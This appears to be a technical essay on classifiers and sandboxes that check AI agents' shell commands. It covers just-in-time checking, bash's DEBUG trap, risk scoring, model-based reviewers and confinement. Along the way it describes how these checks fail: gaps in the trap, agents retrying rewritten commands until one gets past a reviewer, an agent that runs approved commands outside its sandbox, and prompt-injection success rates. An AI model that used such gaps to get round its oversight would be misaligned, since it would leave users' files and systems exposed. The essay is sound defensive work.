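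Debian's scripts also show how much work it would take to describe the programs that scripts run. A classifier with a description of every command that occurs in more than 500 scripts would still lack a description of at least one command in 8,095 scripts, about a quarter of the total. If it had a description of every command that occurs in more than ten scripts, 1,794 scripts, or 5.7 per cent, would still contain a command without one.

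## Can the check wait until bash has expanded the command?

If a classifier can't predict a value, it could let bash run the script up to the command that uses that value, look it up, and check the command before it runs. This is called just-in-time analysis, while ahead-of-time analysis examines the whole script before any of it runs.

Waiting avoids some of the undecidable questions. In the script that runs `./M` and then deletes `scratch.txt`, no general method can tell whether bash will reach the second line. A just-in-time classifier doesn't have to predict this, because it checks the deletion only if `M` halts and bash reaches that line. Waiting also helps with aliases. Once `./foo` has finished, `mystery` has a single value, so the last line has a single parse if the classifier waits until then to parse it.

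### A target that comes from earlier output

Suppose a policy lets an agent read any file in the project but write only inside a folder called `archive`. The agent proposes three commands:

```
name=$(cat current.txt)
mkdir -p archive
cp notes.txt "archive/$name"
```

The first command stores the contents of `current.txt` in `name`, and the third uses them as the name of the copy. If the file contains `monday.txt`, the classifier's information changes as follows:

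| | Before the run | Just before the third command |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `name` | Any text | `monday.txt` |
| Target of `cp` | `archive/` followed by any text | `archive/monday.txt` |
| Files that `cp` may write | Any file the user can write | `archive/monday.txt` |
| Effects so far | None | Bash has read `current.txt` and created `archive` |

The early prediction is broad because the name may contain `..`, which refers to the parent folder. If `current.txt` held `../plan.txt`, the command would overwrite `plan.txt` outside `archive`. A sound classifier has to escalate the script before the run, but it can approve the third command once it has the value.

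If the classifier waits, it only has to consider the few starting states that match what it has just observed, instead of every state in *S*, the set of permitted starting states. The prediction can therefore be much smaller, but it still depends on what is on the disk. If `archive/monday.txt` is a folder, `cp` puts the copy inside it, and if it is a link, `cp` writes to wherever the link points.

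A classifier could have read `current.txt` in advance, but that doesn't work when the value comes from a program whose output the classifier can't calculate.

### PaSh and its holes

PaSh, the system that runs parts of shell scripts in parallel, already makes its decisions this way. An earlier version worked ahead of time and could do little with scripts whose file names came from variables. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues (2022), in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, describe a version that waits. Before the script starts, PaSh finds the commands and pipelines that might be worth speeding up and replaces each with a call to its own engine. Sabar calls these places holes. With holes, the example looks roughly like this:

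```
name=$(cat current.txt)
source jit.sh "$region1"   # mkdir -p archive
source jit.sh "$region2"   # cp notes.txt "archive/$name"
```

The user's own bash runs the new script. At each hole, the engine does four things:

1. It saves the shell state, including variables, options and the last exit status.
2. It sends the original fragment and the saved state to a server, which expands the words and tries to produce a parallel version.
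3. It restores the saved state.
4. It runs the parallel version if there is one, and otherwise the original fragment.

The engine runs through `source`, so any change the fragment makes to the shell state lasts. PaSh behaved exactly like bash on 406 of 408 tests from the POSIX test suite, and on the other two it differed only in the error code it returned. This is good evidence that a program can pause a script, inspect the shell and continue without changing the result.

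Kallas and colleagues mention safety monitoring as another possible use of the design, but PaSh would need changes first. When its server can't handle a fragment, PaSh runs the original fragment, whereas a safety checker would have to stop. The difference matters because the server produced a parallel version for only 713 of the 3,304 fragments it received during the POSIX tests, though many of the others may have been predictable but impossible to run in parallel. PaSh also leaves assignments and the lists of `for` loops outside the holes, because they rarely involve heavy computation. In the example, `cat current.txt` would therefore run without a check.

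Each call to the engine takes about 47 milliseconds. That would hardly slow an agent down for a single command, but a loop that prints `hi` 100 times took 4.7 seconds under PaSh and 0.008 seconds under bash. At the same rate, a loop over 10,000 files would take almost eight minutes longer. A simpler check might be faster, since PaSh's figure includes the time spent trying to produce parallel code.

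### Bash's DEBUG trap

Bash can run code before a command through its DEBUG trap. After `trap check DEBUG`, bash runs `check` before every simple command. It also does so before `for`, `case` and `select` commands and before the first command in a function, according to the manual text copied in Oils' *builtin trap bash.test.sh*. While `check` runs, the variable `BASH_COMMAND` holds the command that bash is about to execute, according to GNU's *Bash Variables*.

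Bash has already parsed the command and replaced any aliases, so the classifier doesn't have to work out where the command begins and ends. But `BASH_COMMAND` holds the text from before expansion. A script in *trap DEBUG after the command but not before the command* (Yu, 2019) prints this variable, and the output still has quotation marks around the argument of `echo`. For the third command of the example, the trap would receive `cp notes.txt "archive/$name"`. The trap runs in the same shell, so it can look up `name` and work out the target. If the command contained `$(cat current.txt)` instead of `$name`, the trap would have no value to look up, because bash wouldn't have run `cat` yet.

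If a developer turns on the `extdebug` option, bash skips any command for which the trap returns a non-zero status. GNU's *dbg support2.tests*, a file from bash's test suite, uses this to skip the assignment `x=2`, so `x` keeps its value of 1. The trap can therefore stop a command that starts no program. The developer should turn the option on after the shell has started. According to GNU's *The Shopt Builtin*, if the option is on from the beginning, bash arranges to run a debugger profile first, which is another file of commands.

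Skipping is a dangerous way to refuse a command. Ramey explained in 2017 that a skipped command doesn't count as having failed. A day later, Ramey pointed out that if someone skips the test of a `while` loop, the test succeeds and bash runs the body. The same rule causes trouble here:

```
cp draft.txt /backup/ && rm draft.txt
```

Suppose a command copies a draft to `/backup` and deletes the original if the copy succeeds, but the policy forbids writing to `/backup` and permits deleting drafts. When the trap refuses the copy, bash skips it, treats it as successful and deletes the only version of the file. A trap that refuses a command should end the whole shell instead.

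The trap also has gaps. By default, functions, subshells and command substitutions don't inherit it, although `extdebug` makes them do so. A group of commands in curly brackets doesn't set it off, so in `{ date; } > today.txt` bash opens and empties `today.txt` before the trap runs for `date`. A separate process, such as the one that `bash build.sh` starts, doesn't have the trap. A script can also remove the trap with `trap - DEBUG`, so the check has to refuse that command.

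### Checks after expansion and at program start

A check can also run after expansion, when the shell has the final words but hasn't yet started the command. ShellPlan repeats its check at this point, on the actual arguments. Bash's DEBUG trap runs before expansion, so a developer who wants such a check has to modify or replace bash.

The classifier then has the exact arguments of built-in commands as well as programs. It can even handle `eval "$x"`, because it has the expanded string to parse. It still can't determine what a program will do, including which other programs it will start.

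A check at `execve`, the system call that starts a program, works outside the shell. It receives the program's path and final arguments, even when Python or a second copy of bash starts the program. But many shell commands never reach `execve`. Bash carries out `cd`, `echo` and `export` itself, and the line `> notes.txt` empties a file without starting a program. With `date > today.txt`, bash empties `today.txt` before it tries to start `date`, so refusing `date` still leaves the file empty. Covering redirections requires also checking the system calls that open files.

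The table shows what a check in each place would receive if `name` is `monday.txt`, `log` is `log.txt` and `tool` is `wc`:

| Command | DEBUG trap | After expansion | Program start |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cp notes.txt "archive/$name"` | The text, with `$name` in it | `cp`, `notes.txt`, `archive/monday.txt` | The same arguments and the path of `cp` |
| `echo done > "$log"` | The text, with `$log` in it | `echo`, `done`, and the target `log.txt` | Nothing |
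| `nice "$tool" notes.txt` | The text, with `$tool` in it | `nice`, `wc`, `notes.txt` | `nice`, and then `wc` |
| `python3 report.py` | The text | `python3`, `report.py` | `python3`, and then any program it starts |

Checks after expansion and checks at program start together cover built-in commands, redirections and programs that start other programs. Neither would detect `report.py` deleting a file through Python's own functions, because the deletion runs no shell command and starts no new program.

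### Stopping halfway

A late refusal can't undo the commands that have already run. Consider an agent that replaces a settings file:

```
mv settings.txt settings.old
cp "$(cat choice.txt)" settings.txt
```

If the check refuses the second command, the project no longer has a `settings.txt`. An ahead-of-time refusal would have left the original in place.

If every command that ran passed a sound check first, the half-finished script has had only permitted effects, wherever it stopped. But a sequence of permitted changes can still leave the project broken, because a policy that lists permitted effects doesn't cover whether the project works.

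Stopping a script partway can leave things broken, but that is sometimes much better than letting it continue. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a games platform. The updater used a command substitution to find its own folder and later deleted the folder's contents. If the user started it by its bare file name, the substitution produced nothing, and the updater deleted everything the user had permission to delete, starting from the top of the file system. A check just before the deletion could have examined the real targets. Stopping there might have left Steam half updated, but the user would have kept their files.

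Lazarek and colleagues replied to an earlier call for the shell to move from ahead-of-time to just-in-time analysis. They argue for analyzing as much as possible before the script runs and using a monitor to stop it where that analysis isn't enough. They acknowledge that monitoring slows the script down and finds errors later.

Checking the fixed parts first avoids many halfway stops. Suppose the three-command example had a fourth line, `cp notes.txt /shared/notes.txt`. Every word in it is literal and the policy forbids the write, so the classifier can refuse the whole script before bash reads `current.txt`. Only commands whose verdict depends on an unknown value need to wait for expansion.

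In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues present SaSh, which checks a script before it runs by simulating it with symbols in place of unknown values. They tested it on 61 programs with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of the bugs, each within a minute and 97 within a second, and gave no false warnings on the corrected programs. It found the Steam bug in the full 450-line updater in 4.8 seconds, although 342 lines separate the substitution from the deletion.

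SaSh can justify a refusal but not an approval, because it is deliberately optimistic. Outside explicit conditions, it assumes that commands succeed. Take these two lines:

```
cd build
rm ./*.tmp
```

Under that assumption, SaSh considers only the case in which `rm` runs inside `build`. If `build` doesn't exist, `cd` fails and `rm` deletes the temporary files in the original directory. A sound ahead-of-time analysis must cover both cases, but a just-in-time check can look up the current directory before `rm` starts.

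Bash can also pause at a better moment. In the three-command example, `name` gets its value from a command that only reads a file. Bash can run that command and then pause while the classifier checks `mkdir` and `cp` together, with `monday.txt` filled in. If the classifier rejects them, nothing on disk has changed. The same approach works in the settings example if the agent reads `choice.txt` into a variable before the `mv`.

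Waiting for expansion doesn't work when the value comes from a command that writes, such as a build tool that creates a file and prints its name. If the check then refuses the full command, a saved copy of the project can restore the files, but nothing can take back a message that an earlier command sent over the network.

### Commands that run during expansion

To find out which file `cp "$(cat choice.txt)" settings.txt` will copy, some program has to run `cat choice.txt`. A check that waits for the expanded arguments would therefore let the inner command run before the check.

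PaSh's server avoids this by doing its own expansion, in fewer than 300 lines of Python. It looks up variables but never runs a command substitution or changes a variable. If it finds `$(...)` or an assigning form such as `${x=foo}`, it stops processing the fragment.

Used as a safety check, Sabar's workaround for bash, running `echo` on each word, would run the inner command too early. If bash then ran the original text, it would expand the substitution again, and the second output might differ from the one the classifier had checked. The output of `echo` also doesn't show how many arguments there are, because `echo 'a b'` and `echo a b` print the same thing.

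It is safer to start with the innermost command. The classifier checks `cat choice.txt`, runs it once and keeps the output. It then checks `cp` with that output as an argument, and starts `cp` with exactly the words it checked. This procedure requires control over expansion, which ShellPlan has and the DEBUG trap doesn't. When using the trap, a developer can instead rewrite the script so that each substitution has its own assignment, like `name=$(cat current.txt)` in the earlier example.

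If the trap refuses a command inside a substitution by ending the shell, only the subshell ends. The outer command may then continue with an empty value in place of the output. An empty value caused the Steam updater to delete files starting from the top of the file system. The main shell therefore has to detect the refusal and stop too.

### Files that change after the check

Checking just before a command starts leaves less time for files to change, but there is always some delay. Another process could replace `archive/monday.txt` with a link after the classifier checks it and before `cp` opens it. If the classifier refers the command to a person, the delay may last for hours, so the classifier should repeat the check after the person answers. A program that opens the file itself, as ShellPlan does for redirections, can check the file it has opened. With `cp`, the classifier can only check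 the path, because `cp` opens the file.

The script's own commands can also cause such changes, because bash runs all parts of a pipeline at the same time:

```
sort names.txt > sorted.txt | wc -l *.txt
```

If `sorted.txt` doesn't exist yet, the arguments of `wc` depend on whether bash creates the file before or after it expands `*.txt`. PaSh expands the words in every part of a pipeline before the pipeline starts. Kallas and colleagues believe this is safe, and their tests support that belief, but they haven't proved it. A classifier that expands the words early and then gives bash the original text could approve a list of files that omits `sorted.txt`, and `wc` could still read that file. Passing `wc` the approved list prevents this, although the count may then leave out a file that bash would have included.

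## What should a classifier do with a command it cannot analyse?

A classifier can deny a command without understanding all of it. Suppose the policy forbids writing to `/shared`, and an agent proposes this line:

```
cp notes.txt /shared/notes.txt; $viewer notes.txt
```

The classifier can't determine which program `$viewer` names, but the copy breaks the policy whichever program it is. If the copy went to a permitted folder instead, the classifier still couldn't allow the line, because it could analyse only the copy.

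The classifier can approve a command only if all its predicted effects *P(c)* are in the permitted set *A*, so one effect outside *A* is enough to deny it. If parsing fails, the classifier has no prediction to compare with the policy. It may still deny the command if it finds signs of danger in the text, but it should not allow the command just because it finds none.

A small bug can reverse this logic. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes one in a research prototype that checks an agent's actions before they run. When parsing failed, one step ignored the failure and passed on an empty list of arguments. The rules then had no file to check, so the prototype allowed the broken command. Jing fixed the bug by making the prototype refuse any command it fails to parse.

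A similar problem appeared when Jing relaxed a rule that sent every action without a file target to review. One recursive deletion moved from review to allow because the program had failed to extract its target. An empty list of targets can mean that a command touches no files or that the program didn't find them, so a classifier has to tell these cases apart before treating the list as harmless.

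Denying every command the classifier cannot analyse would be sound, but given the coverage rates already described, it would block much of an agent's ordinary work. The alternatives differ in their guarantees and drawbacks.

### Returning the command for rewriting

The simplest way to escalate is to refuse the command and give the agent a reason it can act on. ShellPlan, the system that executes its own approved plan, refuses both of these harmless commands under its read-only policy:

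| Proposed command | Reason for refusal | A rewrite that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| `cd src && grep -rn 'def' .` | ShellPlan doesn't support `cd` | `grep -rn 'def' src` |
| `nl -ba src/app.py` | The policy doesn't list `nl` | `grep -n '' src/app.py` |

The rewritten command goes through the same check, so its approval carries the same guarantee as any other. The agent needs an extra turn to rewrite the command, and the output is sometimes slightly different. For example, `grep -n ''` numbers every line, but puts a colon after the number where `nl` puts a tab.

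Li measured how much refusals disrupt work by giving ten models ten harmless tasks each, with no person available to approve anything. ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 of the 100 runs. The agents still finished the task in 36 of those 54 runs, including 27 in which they rewrote the shell command. In four of the ten tasks, Li deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan lacks, so refusals would probably be less frequent in ordinary work.

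Recovery depended heavily on the model. The six most capable models finished all 60 of their tasks without a check and 56 under ShellPlan, while the four smaller models dropped from 33 of 40 to 18. A developer who runs a small model may need refusals that spell out an acceptable form of the command, because a bare reason code will often leave the agent stuck.

Rewriting a command helps when the classifier can't analyse the shell text itself. An agent can replace `$viewer` with `cat`, or replace an unsupported loop with the individual commands it would run. Rewriting does little for `python3 report.py`, because no other way of writing the shell command shows what the Python program does.

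### Asking a person

A person may know what `report.py` does and whether they want it to run now. But the guarantee depends on how much attention they give the question, and the best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier post from the company gave 93 per cent. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since someone who read every prompt closely would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

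Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's model-based reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

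The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own files were at risk and they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its reviewer. The decline over a session matters more for classifier design than the comparison does. It suggests that each unnecessary question makes the next answer less reliable, so a classifier that escalates too often weakens the check it escalates to.

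The classifier can word its question to help the person judge the command. If it only repeats the earlier example, `cp notes.txt "archive/$name"`, the person has to notice that the copy may land outside `archive`. A better prompt would include the warning that the command may overwrite any file the user can write to, and the fact that `$name` comes from `current.txt`. The classifier already has this information, because this is why it escalated the command.

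People also save rules to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as `python`, which in practice permits almost anything. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. A command with an unknown part can't meet that condition, so a person should approve it for one use only.

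Jing enforces this by issuing a one-time credential when someone approves an action. The credential is tied to the operation, the full list of arguments, the identity of each file on disk and a digest of the contents. It fails if the agent changes any of these or submits the action twice. Each check reads the whole list of issued credentials, which took about 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries.

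### Scoring commands for danger

Many classifiers don't try to predict every effect. They estimate how dangerous a command looks and approve it if the estimate is low. The checker in *CARE* is a well-documented example, and it sends only the doubtful cases to a language model:

1. It normalises the text, for instance by removing a `bash -c` wrapper and undoing simple encodings.
2. It calculates four scores: *k* for the kind of command, *f* for the sensitivity of the files, *m* for matches against 139 known patterns, and *t* for suspicious structure.
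3. It combines them as 0.3*k* + 0.3*f* + 0.3*m* + 0.1*t*.
4. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and denies it if the total is 0.35 or more.
5. In between, fixed rules deny the clearest cases and a language model decides the rest.

For example, a command that scores 0.6 for its kind and zero for everything else gets a total of 0.18, which puts it in the middle band.

The test set contained 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. The checker blocked 167 of the dangerous commands and three of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.91 per cent. Its F1 score was 85.64 per cent. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocked commands that really were dangerous:

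> F1 = 2 × 167 / (2 × 167 + 3 + 53) = 85.64%

The 53 in the formula is the number of dangerous commands that got through, almost a quarter of the total. In the version without the language model, lowering the first threshold to 0.10 raised the number caught to 213, but also raised the number of harmless commands blocked to 76.

These figures would be different in daily use, where dangerous commands are rare. *CARE* gives an example in which 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. The checker would stop about 76 of those and about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

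The checker's rule for parse failures is too lenient for a sound analysis. If a command it cannot parse contains no word from the high-risk list, the checker still scores the command and may allow it. That command could run a program called `./tidy` that deletes files. Escalating every parse failure would fix this.

### Asking a language model

Only 23 of the 549 commands in that test reached the language model. It correctly allowed three harmless file transfers that the fixed rules would have blocked, and it allowed no dangerous commands. The result was worse on 600 commands that a model had written from prompts describing attacks. The share of these that passed the checker and ran successfully in a container rose from 37.33 per cent with the language model switched off to 52.50 per cent with it on.

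Without the language model, the checker blocks everything in the middle band, so adding the model can only turn blocks into approvals, which explains the direction of the change. *CARE* gives a plausible reason for the size of the increase: the same model wrote the attacks and judged them.

Li's benchmark compared a different model judge with ShellPlan on the same tasks:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks finished, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
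|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Language model | 6 | 87 | 6.06 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

The language model let agents finish 13 more harmless tasks than ShellPlan did, but six attacks succeeded and each task took about six seconds longer. With only 90 attack runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from 3 to 14 per cent against the language model and from 0 to 4 per cent against ShellPlan. The delay depends on the setup, since Li used a remote model, while a judge running on local hardware in the *CARE* tests took about 46 milliseconds per command.

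A language model can also consider whether the user wanted the action, which no shell analysis covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that does this. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so neither the agent's arguments nor a hostile instruction in a file it has read can sway the reviewer. A quick filter first flags actions, erring towards blocking, and the model then reasons about the flagged ones.

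The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The set of 52 is small, but real actions are more informative than attacks written for a test.

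Returning refusals to the agent makes an error rate like this more serious, because the agent can rewrite the command and try again. If a reviewer misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries three times gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer that rejects one version will often reject a similar one, but the chance still grows with each attempt. A sound check doesn't have this problem, since every version it allows complies with the policy.

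After refusing a command, Anthropic's Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running without one.

A language model's approval therefore doesn't make a command analysable. The model can safely deny additional commands or help phrase a question for a person. Letting it approve a command makes sense only if its error rate is acceptable under the policy, or if something else limits the damage when it is wrong.

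### Running the command under confinement

Confinement can provide that limit, because the operating system enforces it whatever the classifier decided. Let *L* be the set of effects that the confinement permits. If the confinement works, then for every command *c* and every permitted starting state *s*:

> *E(c, s)* ⊆ *L*

This holds even for a command that the classifier can't parse, so the classifier can use *L* as its prediction *P(c)*. If *L* lies inside the permitted set *A*, the classifier can allow the command without analysing it. For example, suppose the policy permits any change within the project, and a sandbox (a confined environment for programs) blocks the network and all writes outside the project. The classifier can then soundly allow `python3 report.py`, even though no analysis of the shell text could justify allowing it.

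This approach is weak in that its limits are coarse. Li tested one agent's sandbox separately from its command checker. In read-only mode, the sandbox prevented every lasting file change in 55 cases where an ordinary inspection program could write a file or start another program. In the mode that permits writes in the workspace, it protected all eight targets among Git's own files and, in line with its policy, allowed all 20 ordinary workspace changes. Those changes can include deleting a day's unsaved work.

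Jing found a similar gap with AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts programs. Of 65 test scripts, 25 had forbidden effects when run unchecked. An AppArmor profile based on the same policy as Jing's prototype let eight of the 25 effects through, because a rule that lets a program write to an area can't stop it from destroying what is already there. The prototype stopped all 25 and blocked none of the eight harmless scripts. Jing wrote both the prototype's rules and the tests, so the results are stronger evidence of AppArmor's limits than of the prototype's effectiveness.

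Confinement also takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability must be configured, and that tasks needing the network or the host machine break the isolation.

Li found that one agent automatically lifted the confinement for commands its classifier had approved. When a command matched one of the user's allow rules, the agent ran it outside the sandbox, even if the user had chosen read-only mode. Users who wrote rules to avoid being asked about harmless inspection programs were also removing their own protection. The agent's checker allowed 39 of the 55 cases above, so those 39 would have run without the sandbox that stopped all 55.

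If both layers stay in place, an approved command's effects lie inside both *A* and *L* when the analysis is sound, and still inside *L* when it is wrong. If approval switches the sandbox off, only the user's own permissions limit a command that was approved by mistake. Confinement can therefore justify approving a command with less analysis, but approval is never a reason to weaken confinement. ShellPlan follows this rule by leaving the operating system's limits unchanged.

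Some commands need more access, and an agent can treat that as a separate request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new network domain. When the model-based reviewer is on, the agent instead lists the hosts a command needs, and the reviewer considers them together with the command.

### Replacing shell text with typed actions

An agent can avoid much of the uncertainty by describing an action in a structured form, without using shell syntax:

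```
operation: copy
source:    /project/notes.txt
target:    /project/archive/monday.txt
```

This request contains no variables to expand, and no alias or function can change its meaning. The checker still has to resolve the two paths on disk, but it doesn't have to parse anything the way bash would.

Jing's prototype is a gate that checks typed actions like this one. An agent can submit them directly or send shell text, which a translator converts into typed actions where it can. The translator labels pipelines, subshells, command substitutions and groups in curly brackets "undecidable", but only because it can't list their parts. A pipeline such as `ls | head` involves no undecidable problem in the mathematical sense.

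Of 216 shell commands that Jing adapted from an earlier benchmark, the translator treated 191 as single actions and ten as sequences, and labelled 15 undecidable. The share that are not single actions would be much higher for coding agents, since about half of the calls in the simulated software company described earlier contained a pipe. For sequences, the gate denies the whole line if it denies any part, and requests a review if the parts act on more than one object.

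The gate returned the expected verdict on all 61 cases in Jing's main test, but the same person wrote both the rules and the cases. The bugs Jing found along the way are more instructive. At one point, two components that produced typed actions used the same field for different purposes, so the gate gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on which component sent it. Typed actions prevent programs from interpreting shell syntax differently, but programs can still interpret a field differently.

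Jing's tests also produced needless escalations when the gate checked whole scripts, because it returned ask for comment lines and for template code around the real commands. Stopping a script at every ask would have blocked all eight harmless scripts. Once Jing removed the template before the check, the gate could stop scripts at both ask and deny without blocking a harmless one. The released version still stops only at deny, so a script that receives an ask verdict runs anyway. To be sound, a classifier has to withhold the command until someone or something resolves the ask.

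The gate also covers only files, so it can't evaluate an action such as a network request by its target. It evaluates each command in a sequence separately, so a change to `PATH` in one doesn't affect its decision on the next. Someone has to define every operation in advance, so agents lose the freedom to combine programs, which is what makes the shell useful to them.

Typed actions work best for common operations, and the shell can handle the rest. Claude Code has dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files. Anthropic allows edits inside the project without a model review because the user can inspect them later through version control.

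### What current agents do

OpenAI and Anthropic document different ways of handling commands that their agents can't fully check. Codex treats a script it can't split as a single call to `bash`. OpenAI describes this as conservative, but that holds only if no rule allows `bash` itself, because such a rule would match every script Codex can't split.

Anthropic says that in one of Claude Code's sandbox modes, a command that runs inside the sandbox needs no approval, while a command that can't run there goes through the usual permission process. Deny rules always apply, and an attempt to delete the home directory or another critical location still triggers a permission prompt. An administrator can make Claude Code stop with an error if the sandbox isn't available.

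While the model-based reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as a rule for every `python` command. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules can't be complete.

Codex also has a mode with automatic review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested Codex and Claude Code on 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent, running each ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review, so the review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with Claude Code's reviewer on. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on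 average without the reviewer, so this test is little evidence of how much the reviewer contributed. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since released a new version of its review.

The agents also differ in what they do when nobody is there to answer. In Li's benchmark, an escalated command didn't run. Claude Code ends the process after repeated refusals. But of the eight agents Li examined, one allows shell commands by default when it runs unattended, and another turns every "ask" into an "allow". In those modes, commands run even when the classifier correctly recognises that it can't analyse them.

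### Choosing a response

The right response depends partly on whether someone could undo any damage. Anthropic's reviewer focuses on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from zero, for a fully reversible action inside the workspace, to ten, for irreversible harm to a whole company.

Whether an effect can be undone depends on the state of the machine as well as the command. Version control can restore a committed file but not uncommitted changes, so Claude Code's reviewer receives the repository's current status before it judges a Git command that could discard work.

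If the classifier can't analyse a command, it can't examine the possible effects one by one, so it has to rely on the confinement and establish that everything in *L* can be undone. A sandbox can meet this condition if it has no network access and the project it works on has a saved copy that it can't reach.

The decision table assumes that the policy permits everything the sandbox allows:

| Cause of uncertainty | Everything the command could do can be undone | Something it could do can't be undone |
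|---|---|---|
| The classifier can't parse the text or doesn't support the syntax | Return it for rewriting, or run it under confinement | Return it for rewriting, and deny it if that fails |
| Aliases or options may change the parse | Run it under confinement | Start a fresh shell with known settings and check again |
| A value is unknown | Run it under confinement | Obtain the value and check again, or ask a person |
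| The classifier has no description of the program | Run it under confinement | Ask a person, and keep the confinement |

If a language model's error rate is acceptable under the policy, the model can answer many of these questions instead of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends an isolated environment alongside the model reviewer, and the company advises users to check important changes to production systems themselves.

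Now suppose that the classifier doesn't support loops, and that the sandbox blocks the network and limits writes to a project with a saved copy. The script `publish.py` posts a report on a public website. The table gives these responses:

| Command | Cause of uncertainty | Can everything be undone? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for f in a.txt b.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done` | Unsupported syntax | Yes, inside the sandbox | Return it for rewriting. The agent can propose `wc -l a.txt b.txt`. |
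| `cp notes.txt "/shared/$name"` | Unknown value | No. It needs access to `/shared`, where it may overwrite a colleague's file. | Obtain `name` and check the full path. If a file is already there, ask a person. |
| `python3 report.py` | No description of the program | Yes, inside the sandbox | Run it under confinement. |
| `python3 publish.py` | No description of the program | No. It needs the network, and other people may read the report at once. | Ask a person. If they agree, open access to that website only. |
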